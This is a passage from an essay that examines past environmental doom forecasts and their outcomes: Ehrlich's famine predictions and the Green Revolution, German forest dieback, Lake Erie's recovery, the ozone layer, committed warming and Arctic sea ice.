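Some of the recovery came from better rain. Drought struck in 1965 and 1966, so measuring the Green Revolution from those years exaggerates its effect. Rice production recovered in 1967–68 to slightly below its pre-drought level. Wheat production exceeded its pre-drought level by 35% that same year and had more than doubled by 1971–72. Good weather can explain a return to the old level, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling.

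Macroscan's *All India Index numbers of Area, Production & Yield of Wheat* lists yield and area separately. Between 1964–65 and 1971–72, India's wheat yield rose by 51%, about 6% a year, and the area under wheat rose by 43%. Farmers may have gained much of that area by replacing other crops or by growing an extra winter crop on land they already farmed, so the increase does not prove Ehrlich wrong about unfarmed land. But his question, whether new land could be farmed, left out much of what farmers could do with existing farmland.

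Ehrlich also quoted a more precise forecast, by Louis Bean. Bean thought India's grain output had reached its maximum and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years. Output was within that range in 1968–69, exceeded it the next year, and was 12 million tonnes above the top of the range in 1970–71.

Still, the margin was thin. Total grain output in 1971–72 was 18% higher than in 1964–65, but the population had grown by about 16%, so Indians had hardly any more grain per head than before the drought. After another bad monsoon in 1972, they had about 9% less. The comparison is a demanding one, because 1964–65 had been an exceptionally good year. But wheat supplied nearly nine-tenths of the increase in grain. Without the extra wheat, output per head in 1971–72 would have been about 12% below its 1964–65 level, though the shortfall would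 have been somewhat smaller if farmers had planted other crops on the land.

Some historians suspect that the new wheat did not prevent a famine because none was coming. A summary of recent research that GMWatch republished argues that overpopulation was not the reason India imported American wheat. The History News Network article complains that writers who credit Borlaug with saving "billions" of lives cite no data and take the number from the forecasts that failed. That criticism of the number is right, because a forecast of deaths that may have been baseless can't show how many lives were saved.

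Judging by official figures, the Paddocks and Ehrlich may have partly misdiagnosed India's food problem. In the Reserve Bank of India's longer series, grain output grew by less than 1% a year from 1958–59 to 1963–64. Including the bumper harvest of 1964–65 raises the growth rate to 2.5%, slightly faster than population. They wrote just after two droughts, when it was natural to take the gloomier view. Still, India did need much more grain by 1975, and it got it largely from seeds, fertiliser and water that had been dismissed as too late. In the 1975–76 crop year, which began in the year named in the Paddocks' title, India harvested a record 121 million tonnes.

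A more hopeful forecast was public at the time. When Snow spoke at Fulton, Time also quoted Addeke Boerma, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, who called the situation precarious but expected the high-yield grains to prevent mass famine. He thought the rich countries might soon have too much food.

### The famines that did come

Famines still occurred in the 1970s. Drought reached the Sahel, the belt of land south of the Sahara, in the late 1960s, and the famine there peaked in 1972. Deaths there are hard to count, but a common estimate is about 100,000. Ethiopia lost perhaps 200,000 people or more in the same years. The official toll of the 1974 famine in Bangladesh was about 26,000, but independent estimates go as high as 1.5 million. Later in the decade, many hundreds of thousands of Cambodians starved under the Khmer Rouge.

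Famine probably killed a few million people in the 1970s, compared with well over ten million in the 1940s and between 15 and 45 million in the Chinese famine of 1959–61 alone. The toll fell again in the 1980s, to perhaps one or two million, with Ethiopia the worst case. Even if four million people died of famine in the 1970s, that is a fiftieth of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" can mean.

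The forecasters correctly predicted large famines and some of the regions affected, but they were wrong about the scale by a huge factor, and often about the cause. Garcia (1981), in *Nature Pleads Not Guilty*, notes that the Sahel drought was no worse than some earlier in the century, which suggests that lack of rain alone cannot explain the famine. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974 than in 1973 or 1975. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and rice prices soared. People starved because they could not afford the food that was available, which a calculation of land, yields and population would not show.

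The world death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to about 11 at the end of the 1970s. Time's *What to Do*, an article from the mid-1970s, reported rising death rates in parts of Central America, in ten African countries and in some rural areas of India, but Ehrlich had said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise for the world as a whole.

Ehrlich's prediction would still be wrong if we counted everyone who died of hunger in a broader sense, including children whom malnutrition left too weak to survive measles or diarrhoea. Over several decades, such deaths could well reach hundreds of millions, but Ehrlich had already taken them into account. He put them at three and a half million or more in 1968 and called them "a mere handful" beside what was coming, so their continuation cannot be the new disaster he predicted.

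### Deciding which countries to feed

The Paddocks wanted the United States to respond to the shortage they foresaw by applying triage to hungry nations. In triage, doctors in a crowded battlefield hospital may treat only the wounded whom treatment can save, leaving untreated both those who will die whatever happens and those who will live without help. The Paddocks judged that Libya and the Gambia would get through without food aid, that Pakistan and Tunisia should receive it, and that India, Egypt and Haiti "can't be saved".

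Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of this plan. He wanted to tie food aid to population control. He thought the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and should have supplied helicopters and surgical instruments to help. He accepted that this might be coercion, "but coercion in a good cause."

If the United States had refused India grain in the mid-1960s, it would have done so just before the new wheat arrived in quantity. The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine* describes how the Americans instead sent South Asia about a fifth of their 1965 wheat harvest, in more than 600 ships, and used a supertanker in the Bay of Bengal as a floating harbour because Indian ports could not handle the volume. The agricultural economist Lester Brown, who had raised the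 alarm, believed this prevented a famine. Critics of the overpopulation story would dispute how close one was. But if India was as hungry as the Paddocks believed, stopping the ships would have killed a great many people who needed help for only another year or two.

Partridge explained in 1980 why the comparison with a hospital is misleading. A wounded soldier either lives or dies, but no famine kills a whole nation, and the Paddocks never said what it would mean for one to "survive", a complaint Trumbo had already made. The army doctor also has to decide once and quickly, whereas a government can reconsider at each harvest. The Paddocks had listed "inadequate leadership" among the things that made disaster inevitable, but leaders change. Partridge concluded that no country belonged in the hopeless group. That may go too far for a single bad year, when aid can arrive too late, but it seems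 right about a nation's prospects over a decade.

### Ehrlich's defence

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, the original's uncredited co-author, stood by the book and said it had drawn attention to population and the environment. They regretted its imaginary scenarios, which critics had treated as predictions, and suggested that its most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future.

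The point about scenarios is fair, but it does not apply to the prologue, where Ehrlich stated in his own voice that hundreds of millions of people were going to starve. New dangers to the climate or to wildlife, however serious, do not make a forecast of famine in the 1970s correct. *The Ehrlich Legacy* (Kloor, 2009) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who ranked *The Population Bomb* third among the ten worst books in international relations and gave as his first reason that Ehrlich was "wrong on the specifics".

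The book was probably not a self-defeating warning, because Borlaug's programme was 25 years old when Ehrlich published, and India had already sown the record crop. Earlier warnings may have helped. Ehrlich mentions a 1959 prediction by the Indian government that food production would fall seriously short by 1965–66, and that kind of warning gives officials a reason to look for better seed.

Ehrlich's strongest argument was that more food could only "delay the day of reckoning" unless births fell. Borlaug largely agreed. In his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), he described the new crops as a temporary success that had given people a breathing space of about three decades. If population had kept doubling every 25 or 35 years, the new crops would only have postponed famine. But birth rates fell across most of the world, in many countries without compulsion,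 and Indian women now have an average of about two children. This weakened the cause of the feared famine, so the outcome looks much more like a reversal than a delay, though farmers still have to feed more than twice as many people as in 1968.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and the obituaries reopened the argument. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* reports critics' view that he never admitted his famine predictions might have been wrong. The World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026) defends him for showing how many more people became exposed to hunger as the population grew. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, points to countries such as Japan, South Korea and China, where governments now worry about too few births. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*,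 credits him with alerting the public to environmental damage but says his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

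## Separate a wrong diagnosis from a successful rescue: dying forests and Lake Erie

India needed much more grain in the 1960s, whether or not the famine forecasts were sound, but people still disagree about whether West Germany's forests faced a disaster. In autumn 1981, Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* quoted Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist in Göttingen, as saying that the first great forests would die out within five years and could "no longer be saved."

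Ulrich's verdict of irreversibility was unusually plain. He gave a deadline, the end of 1986, and allowed for no rescue, though he did not say which forests he meant. Others in the article were more careful. The chief forester of a small town in the Black Forest gave a conditional warning that people would have to rename it the Gray Forest "if things continue this way".

By February 1983 the forests were an election issue. In a second Der Spiegel article, translated in *The Media Warns of “Forest Dieback and Acid Rain”* (German History in Documents and Images, 1983), one politician thought it was "five minutes to twelve" for the forests, and the head of the forest owners' association thought it might already be five past. The first national inventory had found damage on 562,000 hectares, or 7.7% of the forest. A federation of citizens' groups put the share at about 30%.

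### From chimney to root

Ulrich had studied forest soils for years in the Solling hills, and *Acid rain and air pollution*, a history of the subject, credits him with linking sulphur from the air to aluminium in the ground. The process has several steps:

1. Power stations, smelters and refineries release sulphur dioxide when they burn fuel that contains sulphur. West German chimneys emitted about 3.5 million tonnes a year.
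2. Sunlight and moisture turn the gas into acids, which come down in rain and fog, sometimes more than a thousand kilometres away. Tall chimneys, which were cheaper than filters, spread the pollution from industrial cities to remote hills.
3. Conifers catch a lot of it because they keep their needles all winter. According to *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains*, more than 200 kilograms of sulphur per hectare reached the ground each year under mature spruce there when pollution was at its worst.
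4. In the soil, the acid displaces calcium, magnesium and potassium. Trees need these nutrients, which also help to neutralise acid, and rain washes them away.
5. When few of them are left, aluminium dissolves out of the soil minerals and damages the fine roots. The weakened tree then succumbs to drought, frost or insects.

The last two steps would make the damage very hard to undo. Acid rain stops soon after emissions stop, but rock releases new calcium and magnesium so slowly that a poisoned soil could go on killing trees for decades after the air is clean. Sulphur dioxide can also injure needles directly, and if that is what kills the trees, the survivors should recover about as soon as the air is clean. So whether the forests could still be saved depended heavily on whether the main damage came through the soil or through the air.

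### The clean-up and the surveys

On 1 July 1983, West Germany set strict emission limits for furnaces with a thermal capacity above 50 megawatts. Power companies had to install equipment to remove sulphur from smoke, which cost roughly DM 15 billion by 1988. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, reports that sulphur dioxide emissions in the western states fell by 89% by 1993. In Lower Saxony, large furnaces emitted 250,000 tonnes of sulphur oxides in 1983, 174,000 in 1986, 68,000 in 1988 and 22,000 in 1994, according to the Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium's *Grossfeuerungsanlagen Jahresemissionen 1983 bis 2016*.

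Foresters also began to inspect tree crowns every year at points on a four-kilometre grid. They estimated how much foliage each tree lacked and sorted the trees into five classes, from healthy (at most 10% missing) to dead. If the forests were dying, trees should have moved into worse classes year by year.

The forests did not die as predicted. In *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, the botanist Otto Kandler reviewed the surveys from 1984 to 1992 and found no steep rise in damage and no increase in tree deaths. The timber industry had expected to fell an extra 10 million cubic metres in 1984, about a fifth of a normal year's harvest, but never needed to. Kandler's *Epidemiological Evaluation of the Development of Waldsterben in Germany* describes another forecast, that every spruce and fir on the permanent observation plots in Baden-Württemberg would be dead by 1990–92.

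### Two accounts of the same outcome

Kandler concluded that the theory of *Waldsterben*, or forest death, was wrong. Kandler and Innes (1995), in *Air pollution and forest decline in Central Europe*, agreed that pollution had killed trees in a few places, mostly in the Czech Republic and eastern Germany. Elsewhere they saw little sign that it had thinned the crowns over large areas, and trees were growing faster than ever recorded. The conservation group BUND Naturschutz, in *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*, says instead that public pressure forced the government to act and that the 1983 rules saved many forests by cutting the sulphur that reached them by 80–90%.

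Both accounts are consistent with what happened in West Germany, which took fright, cleaned up and kept its forests. They differ over what would have happened if it had done nothing, which nobody could observe. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm therefore looks like a false alarm afterwards. The forestry professor Schäffer (2023), in *Was bleibt vom „Waldsterben“*, calls this the prevention paradox and says that the absence of the worst case is no argument against precautions. That is true, but people who raised a baseless alarm can make the same argument.

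Comparing forest health with the timing of sulphur cuts in different places can help us choose between the two accounts. If cleaner air saved the trees, they should recover after sulphur falls, later in places that cleaned up later, and not at all where nobody cleaned up. If the forests were never dying, their health should not follow this pattern.

### Did the trees recover before the sulphur fell?

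The timing of the emission cuts doesn't fit well with the claim that they saved the forests. At the end of Ulrich's five years, large furnaces in Lower Saxony were still emitting 70% as much sulphur as in 1983, and the biggest drop came two years later. West Germany's total emissions had fallen by only a sixth between 1974 and 1982, from 3.6 million tonnes to 3.0 million. If the forests had been past saving in 1981, such small cuts are unlikely to have kept them alive.

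Tree rings also show an early recovery. Büntgen (2014) compiled ring widths from 14,136 living silver firs and old building timbers. Growth in central Europe dropped sharply in the 1970s and surged after about 1982, before the new rules took effect. Büntgen still credits pollution control, together with a climate that had warmed without becoming drier. This is possible, since emissions had begun to fall, but the end of the 1970s droughts may explain as much of the recovery. Büntgen also notes that the recent rings come only from trees that survived, so they may understate the dieback and exaggerate the recovery.

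Kandler's argument from timing is weaker than it looks. Sulphur dioxide in the air of the Ruhr, the country's industrial heartland, fell from over 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to 30 in the late 1980s, and much of that fall came before the alarm. But some of it came from building taller chimneys, which sent the gas elsewhere. Der Spiegel had complained in 1981 that taller chimneys were making the air worse in the Black Forest and the Bavarian Forest.

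His experimental evidence is better. Researchers enclosed branches of living spruces in the Bavarian Forest and the Alps in chambers for up to four years, supplying some with ordinary air and others with purified air. The two sets photosynthesised equally well, so the ordinary air was apparently not harming the needles. In another experiment, researchers sprayed a plot of 80-year-old spruces with strongly acid rain for six years and spread lime on a second plot to neutralise its soil. After eight years, the crowns in the acid plot looked slightly better than those of untreated trees, and the crowns in the limed plot slightly worse. Ulrich's theory implies the opposite. Eight years is a short time in the life of a spruce, but Ulrich had predicted that the forests would die within five.

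### The Ore Mountains, where forests did die

Whole forests died on the ridge between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, near power stations that burned sulphur-rich brown coal. *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification* (Hruška, Oulehle and colleagues, 2023) puts the loss on the Czech side at about 40,000 hectares, including damaged stands that foresters cut down for timber. In 1983 Der Spiegel described grey skeletons of spruce there and wrote that the vegetation had collapsed "apparently irreversibly", since newly planted trees soon died as well.

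That verdict also proved wrong, but this time because of a rescue. Czech mines produced less coal after 1989, and power stations installed sulphur-removal equipment between 1993 and 1999. Sulphur dioxide on the ridge fell from 93 micrograms per cubic metre in the mid-1980s to about 10 in the late 1990s. Hruška and colleagues measured the rings of surviving spruces at four sites. In the 1980s the trees had grown more than 40% less than their long-term average, but by about 2000 they had fully recovered. The timing fits the rescue account, unlike that of the fir recovery further west, which had begun almost two decades earlier.

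The same study modeled the soil at one site where foresters had not spread lime. In the model, the soil's base saturation, which is the share of its storage sites that hold nutrients such as calcium, fell from 19% in 1850 to 6% in 2018 and is projected to reach only 7% by 2050. Ulrich was therefore right that the soil would take a very long time to heal, but the trees there recovered anyway, about as well as those on limed soil.

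An accident in the winter of 1995–96 supported the same conclusion. The power stations began filtering out their alkaline dust before they removed the sulphur, so less dust was left to neutralise the acid. Fog froze onto the spruces as rime, some of it more acidic than vinegar. Trees at the unlimed site lost their two youngest years of needles, and growth was poor across the area for two years before returning to normal in 1998. Because the soil had not changed, the injury seems to have come mainly through the air, which people could clean, at least in these mountains. However, most of the old stands had already gone, so the trees that were measured may have been unusually hardy.

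A smaller rescue took place in the Harz Mountains, which straddled the border between East and West Germany. *Rapid recovery of stem increment in Norway spruce at reduced SO2 levels* (Zimmermann and Bade, 2012) reported that two damaged spruce stands at high elevation grew well again soon after sulphur dioxide levels fell.

East Germany comes closest to showing what would have happened without a clean-up. According to the *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1990* (1990), the country emitted between 5.2 and 5.6 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year from 1985 to 1989, far more than West Germany, from less than half the area. If forests were going to die on a wide scale anywhere, one would expect it there, but Kandler and Innes found dead forests only in specific places. The comparison is rough because East Germany did not survey its trees in a compatible way.

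### Thin crowns and dying trees

The surveys measured missing foliage, which is a poor guide to whether a tree is dying. In 1924 the Bavarian forestry official Rebel estimated that 21% to 51% of the forest in various parts of Bavaria was "endangered or irreversibly diseased". Those forests were still there sixty years later. Kandler also cites a count of about 2,000 spruces on old and new postcards. Before 1925, 16% to 41% of the trees had clearly thin crowns, compared with 16% to 21% in 1975–85.

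A tree can also look its worst after it has begun to recover. One spruce in Munich grew least in the dry summer of 1976 and had started to grow faster again by 1980, but it kept losing needles until 1982, when an inspector would have classed it as severely damaged. By 1987 it had regrown most of its foliage. When foresters eventually felled it, they found that root fungi had been attacking it. Talkner (2025), in *Forstliches Umweltmonitoring für Sachsen-Anhalt*, calls crown thinning an "unspecific" sign, and it cannot by itself show which stress is responsible.

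On this evidence, Ulrich was wrong in 1981 to say that West Germany's great forests were about to die. The danger was real on the most polluted ridges, and cutting sulphur emissions removed it. It is much harder to say how far the damage would have spread by 2000 without the 1983 rules. *A chronology of global air quality* reports that there is still no consensus on how much of the damage each pollutant caused. Ulrich himself was more cautious by 1993, when he wrote that nobody can know everything about a forest, and that one can test ideas about cause and effect there only by trying to refute them.

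The crowns have since become thinner. German sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 5.46 million tonnes in 1990 to 199,000 in 2024, a 96% drop, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *Schwefeldioxid-Emissionen nach Quellkategorien* (2026). Yet the share of trees with full crowns fell from around 40% in the 1980s to 21% in the 2025 survey, the newspaper junge Welt reports. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ministerin Gentges warnt vor Waldschäden* (2026) describes record thinning in Baden-Württemberg, and Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Verschnaufpause vorbei* (2026) attributes the end of a short recovery there to heat. Bark beetles had infested about half of the damaged trees in the 2024 national survey, according to the Thünen-Institut (2025). The causes are different, so this decline does not vindicate Ulrich, but the false alarm of 1981 does not show that German forests are safe.

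### Lake Erie

American newspapers began calling Lake Erie dead in the 1960s. Time was more careful, writing in August 1969 that the lake was in danger of dying by suffocation. In Dr. Seuss's children's book *The Lorax* (1971), the Lorax has heard that things are just as bad in Lake Erie as in the story's polluted pond.

Lake Erie was full of life, much of it algae. Fishermen still landed tens of millions of pounds of fish a year, though mostly of the cheaper kinds. People called the lake dead because the beaches were foul, prized fish such as the blue pike had almost vanished, and the bottom water of the central basin ran out of oxygen in late summer.

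The main cause was phosphorus from sewage, detergents and farms. Algae need it, and in many lakes they run short of it before any other nutrient. In 1973 the ecologist David Schindler and colleagues hung a curtain across a small lake in Ontario and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one, which turned green. This let them directly compare what happened with and without the suspected cause, a comparison that had been lacking for the German forests.

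Dead algae sink, and the bacteria that break them down use up oxygen. In summer, warm water floats on the cold water below and keeps fresh oxygen from reaching it. Algae grown on one gram of phosphorus use about 140 grams of oxygen as they decay. The cold layer in Erie's central basin is often only a few metres thick. Four metres of it hold about 44 grams of oxygen under each square metre of surface, and algae grown on a third of a gram of phosphorus could use all of that. In the late 1960s the lake was receiving around one gram of phosphorus per square metre a year, or some 28,000 tonnes in total.

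The United States and Canada agreed in 1972 to reduce this. Like the later ozone treaty, their agreement covered a chemical that governments could measure and control at its source. Cities improved their sewage works, several governments restricted phosphates in detergents, and by the mid-1980s the lake was receiving about 11,000 tonnes of phosphorus a year. Water stays in Erie for less than three years on average, so the lake responded quickly. Ohio's anglers caught roughly a hundred thousand walleye a year in the mid-1970s and millions a year in the late 1980s. Cleaner water helped, but so did the closing of the fishery in 1970 because of mercury contamination and the catch limits that followed, which gave the fish time to breed. Mayflies, which had disappeared from the western basin in the 1950s, came back in the 1990s, but the blue pike never returned. Seuss dropped the line about Lake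 Erie from later printings after two researchers in Ohio wrote to him about the recovery.

Part of the recovery did not last. Toxic algal blooms returned to the western basin in the mid-1990s, and in August 2014 Toledo told about 400,000 people not to drink their tap water, a warning that lasted more than two days. Although total phosphorus had not returned to its old level, more of the phosphorus running off farmland into the Maumee River was dissolved, a form that algae can use at once. Heavy spring rain washed it into the lake just before the growing season. The sewage works that had contributed so much to the recovery in the 1970s did not treat fertiliser runoff from fields.

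In 2015 Ohio, Michigan and Ontario promised to cut the phosphorus entering the western basin by 40% by 2025, and they missed that date. Walleye are plentiful, but the blooms still come every summer, usually larger after a wet spring, and the deep water of the central basin still runs short of oxygen.

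## Tell a long delay from a permanent loss: ozone, warming and polar ice

The ozone layer could not respond as fast as Lake Erie did, because some of the gases that damage it stay in the air for about a century. Someone who saw no improvement after five years of effort might have concluded that the damage was permanent.

To tell a slow recovery from a permanent loss, it helps to ask how long recovery would take once the cause is gone, and whether anything would still prevent it. It also matters whether the conclusion comes from a single model or whether measurements and other models support it.

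### The ozone layer

The best-known ozone warnings from 1974 to 1990 said that the damage would take a long time to heal, not that nobody could stop it. They therefore don't belong among the failed predictions of doom, where people often list the ozone hole.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They estimated that the gases last 40 to 150 years, and noted that the atmosphere might need about that long to recover even if people released less. Rowland reportedly told his wife that the work was going well but looked like the end of the world. Yet he probably did not think it was too late to act, because he then campaigned for years to get CFCs out of spray cans.

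Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in several steps:

1. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground and do not wash out in rain, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, which holds about 90% of the world's ozone.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
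4. Further reactions release the chlorine from the chlorine monoxide, and it attacks another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy many thousands of them.
5. Most of the chlorine is normally locked up in compounds that leave ozone alone. Over Antarctica in winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form, and reactions on the cloud particles turn those compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, ozone disappears within weeks.

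Early models of ozone loss left out the reactions on cloud particles. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. So agreement between models doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they can all omit the same process.

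None of the five steps blocks recovery. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, and the Antarctic hole fills in every summer after the vortex breaks up. The hole returns the next spring because the chlorine is still in the stratosphere.

The chlorine takes a long time to leave the atmosphere. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, gives CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, a lifetime of more than 100 years. If the lifetime were exactly 100 years, the share left *t* years after emissions stopped would be e^(−t/100), which is 67% after 40 years and 37% after a century. In the late 1980s the amount of CFC-12 in the air was growing by about 4% a year, even though sunlight destroyed about 1% of it each year. Yearly emissions were therefore about 5% of the total in the air, so people had to cut them by about four-fifths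 just to stop the growth.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Chlorine would have kept rising under those terms, but governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Industry developed substitutes, first HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone, and then HFCs, which do hardly any but are strong greenhouse gases. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023) reports that world consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98% between 1986 and 2008. Total chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere peaked about a decade after the treaty, and at middle latitudes it was 18% below its peak by the end of 2022.

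In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without the treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17% of its ozone, and by 2065 it had lost two-thirds. The polar holes lasted all year, and summer sunlight at middle latitudes became strong enough to burn skin in minutes. In a later simulation, published in 2021, the extra CFCs, together with the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants, would have added about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100. Both results assume that the world never reacts, which is unlikely if people were burning within minutes of going outside. The 2022 assessment calls growth of 3% to 3.5% a year an "extreme" scenario. But even if governments had acted once the burns began, the chlorine would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades.

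### Recovery dates that keep moving

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year. In November, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said in a statement with NASA that it still expected the layer to recover later this century (NOAA, 2026).

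Some of the global recovery will come from rising carbon dioxide rather than from the treaty, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which increases ozone there. In the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, the 2022 assessment found no sign of recovery yet, although models simulate a small one.

The projected recovery date has also been getting later. Lickley (2024) compared successive assessments' projections of when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes would fall back to their 1980 level. The projected year was 2049 in the 2006 assessment and 2066 in the 2022 assessment, which was still more than forty years away.

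The slow recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer differs from permanent damage because the cause is measurably shrinking. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. Estimates of when they will return to that level were too optimistic, but the decline is clear.

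People can also do something about several causes of the delay. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) now puts the leakage at about 3.6%, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If nobody acts, the leakage could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Unreported production of another gas, CFC-11, could have delayed the Antarctic ozone hole's recovery by about two years in one scenario modelled in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. Monitoring stations detected it, and emissions fell substantially after scientists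 traced at least half of them to their source region. Old building insulation and landfills are harder to deal with. They still hold banned chemicals, which slowly escape, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) notes.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year reveals very little about recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and Newman estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with as much chlorine and bromine in the air as in 2000. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, separated the treaty's effect from such swings by looking for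 the pattern of recovery across heights and months that falling chlorine should produce. They found it with 95% confidence, which is much better evidence of a rescue than anyone has for West Germany's forests.

### Warming that was supposed to be locked in

In 2007 the IPCC reported that the world would warm by about 0.1 °C a decade for two decades even if greenhouse gases and aerosols stayed at their 2000 levels. This often reached the public as a claim that decades of further warming were inevitable, whatever happened to emissions.

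The IPCC's statement was about constant concentrations, not zero emissions. Oceans and plants absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, so to keep the concentration constant, people would have to keep emitting enough to replace what is absorbed. The modellers had calculated what would happen if concentrations stayed constant, but the popular version applied their result to every course of action, including stopping emissions.

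A simple energy balance explains why this matters:

T = (F − N) ÷ λ

Here T is the warming so far, F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, N is the heat going into the ocean, and λ is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. With round numbers close to today's, F is 2.6 watts per square metre, N is 0.9 and λ is 1.3, so T is 1.3 °C.

If concentrations stay constant, F stays at 2.6. The ocean slowly warms and takes up less heat, so N shrinks towards zero and the warming rises from 1.3 to 2.0 °C. This rise is the warming "in the pipeline". If emissions stop, N also shrinks, but so does F, because oceans and plants keep removing carbon dioxide. By the time N has fallen to 0.4, F might have fallen to 2.1, which leaves the warming at 1.3 °C.

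In 2010 the climate scientists Damon Matthews and Andrew Weaver set out the difference between the two cases in a short article, *Committed climate warming*. They argued that further warming depends on further emissions, and that the climate system itself does not commit the world to it.

The two effects need not cancel exactly, but the result does not rest on one model. In 2020 Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models in which emissions stopped after a trillion tonnes of carbon had been released. Fifty years later the average change in temperature was −0.07 °C, but the models ranged from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of further warming. In some, warming continued for centuries. The best estimate is therefore close to zero, but the true figure could be slightly above or below it.

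That experiment covered only carbon dioxide. Burning coal and oil also produces aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet and wash out of the air within weeks. If people stopped all emissions at once, this cooling would vanish first and temperatures would jump before declining. Michelle Dvorak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that, because of this jump, the world had a 42% chance of reaching 1.5 °C and a 2% chance of reaching 2 °C even if all emissions had stopped in 2021. So the old claim was partly right about the years just after a sudden stop, but not for the reason people usually gave.

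The phrase "in the pipeline" still causes this confusion. "Global Warming in the Pipeline," a 2023 paper by James Hansen and colleagues, estimated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by 10 °C if they stayed in the air. The paper states explicitly that this is not committed warming, and that a rapid end to emissions would prevent most of it. Readers who saw only the number could easily have concluded that the warming was unavoidable.

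In practice the world will keep warming for some time, because nobody is going to shut down every power station, car and steelworks tomorrow. That is a forecast, like the treasurer's "probably", and it doesn't mean that cutting emissions is useless.

### Why the warming stays

In 2009 the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated that temperatures would stay close to their peak for at least 1,000 years after carbon dioxide emissions ended. Seas would keep rising for centuries as the deep ocean warmed and expanded.

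The warming that has already happened is irreversible in the IPCC's sense, on any time scale that matters to people now alive, but most further warming is still avoidable. Matthews and Solomon titled their 2013 article on this distinction *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*. The two ideas are easy to confuse because people can use "it's too late" to mean either that warming will last or that it will continue.

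Natural recovery is slow, but people might speed it up by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet at the same rate, lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C means removing about 220 billion tonnes, more than the world emits in five years. Nobody can remove that much today. In 2024 a team led by Carl-Friedrich Schleussner warned that even if the world overshoots a temperature and comes back down, some of the losses on the way, including higher seas, will remain.

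### Arctic summer sea ice

In September 2007 the Arctic Ocean's ice shrank to about 4.2 million square kilometres, far below any earlier minimum in the satellite record. Ron Lindsay and Jinlun Zhang had already written in 2005 that the late 1980s and early 1990s could be considered a tipping point, after which the ice kept thinning because of its own feedbacks.

After the record, several scientists predicted when the summer ice would disappear. The NASA scientist Jay Zwally said in December 2007 that, at the rate the ice was melting, the ocean could be nearly free of ice at the end of summer by 2012. The oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski told the BBC that his group's projection of 2013 might already be too conservative. In 2012 the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams told The Guardian that the final collapse was under way and would probably be complete by 2015 or 2016.

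Zwally's statement depended on the recent rate continuing, and Maslowski was defending a projection. Wadhams came closest to a firm declaration, though he too said "probably". He was also calling for urgent work on ways to cool the planet, so he evidently thought something could still be done.

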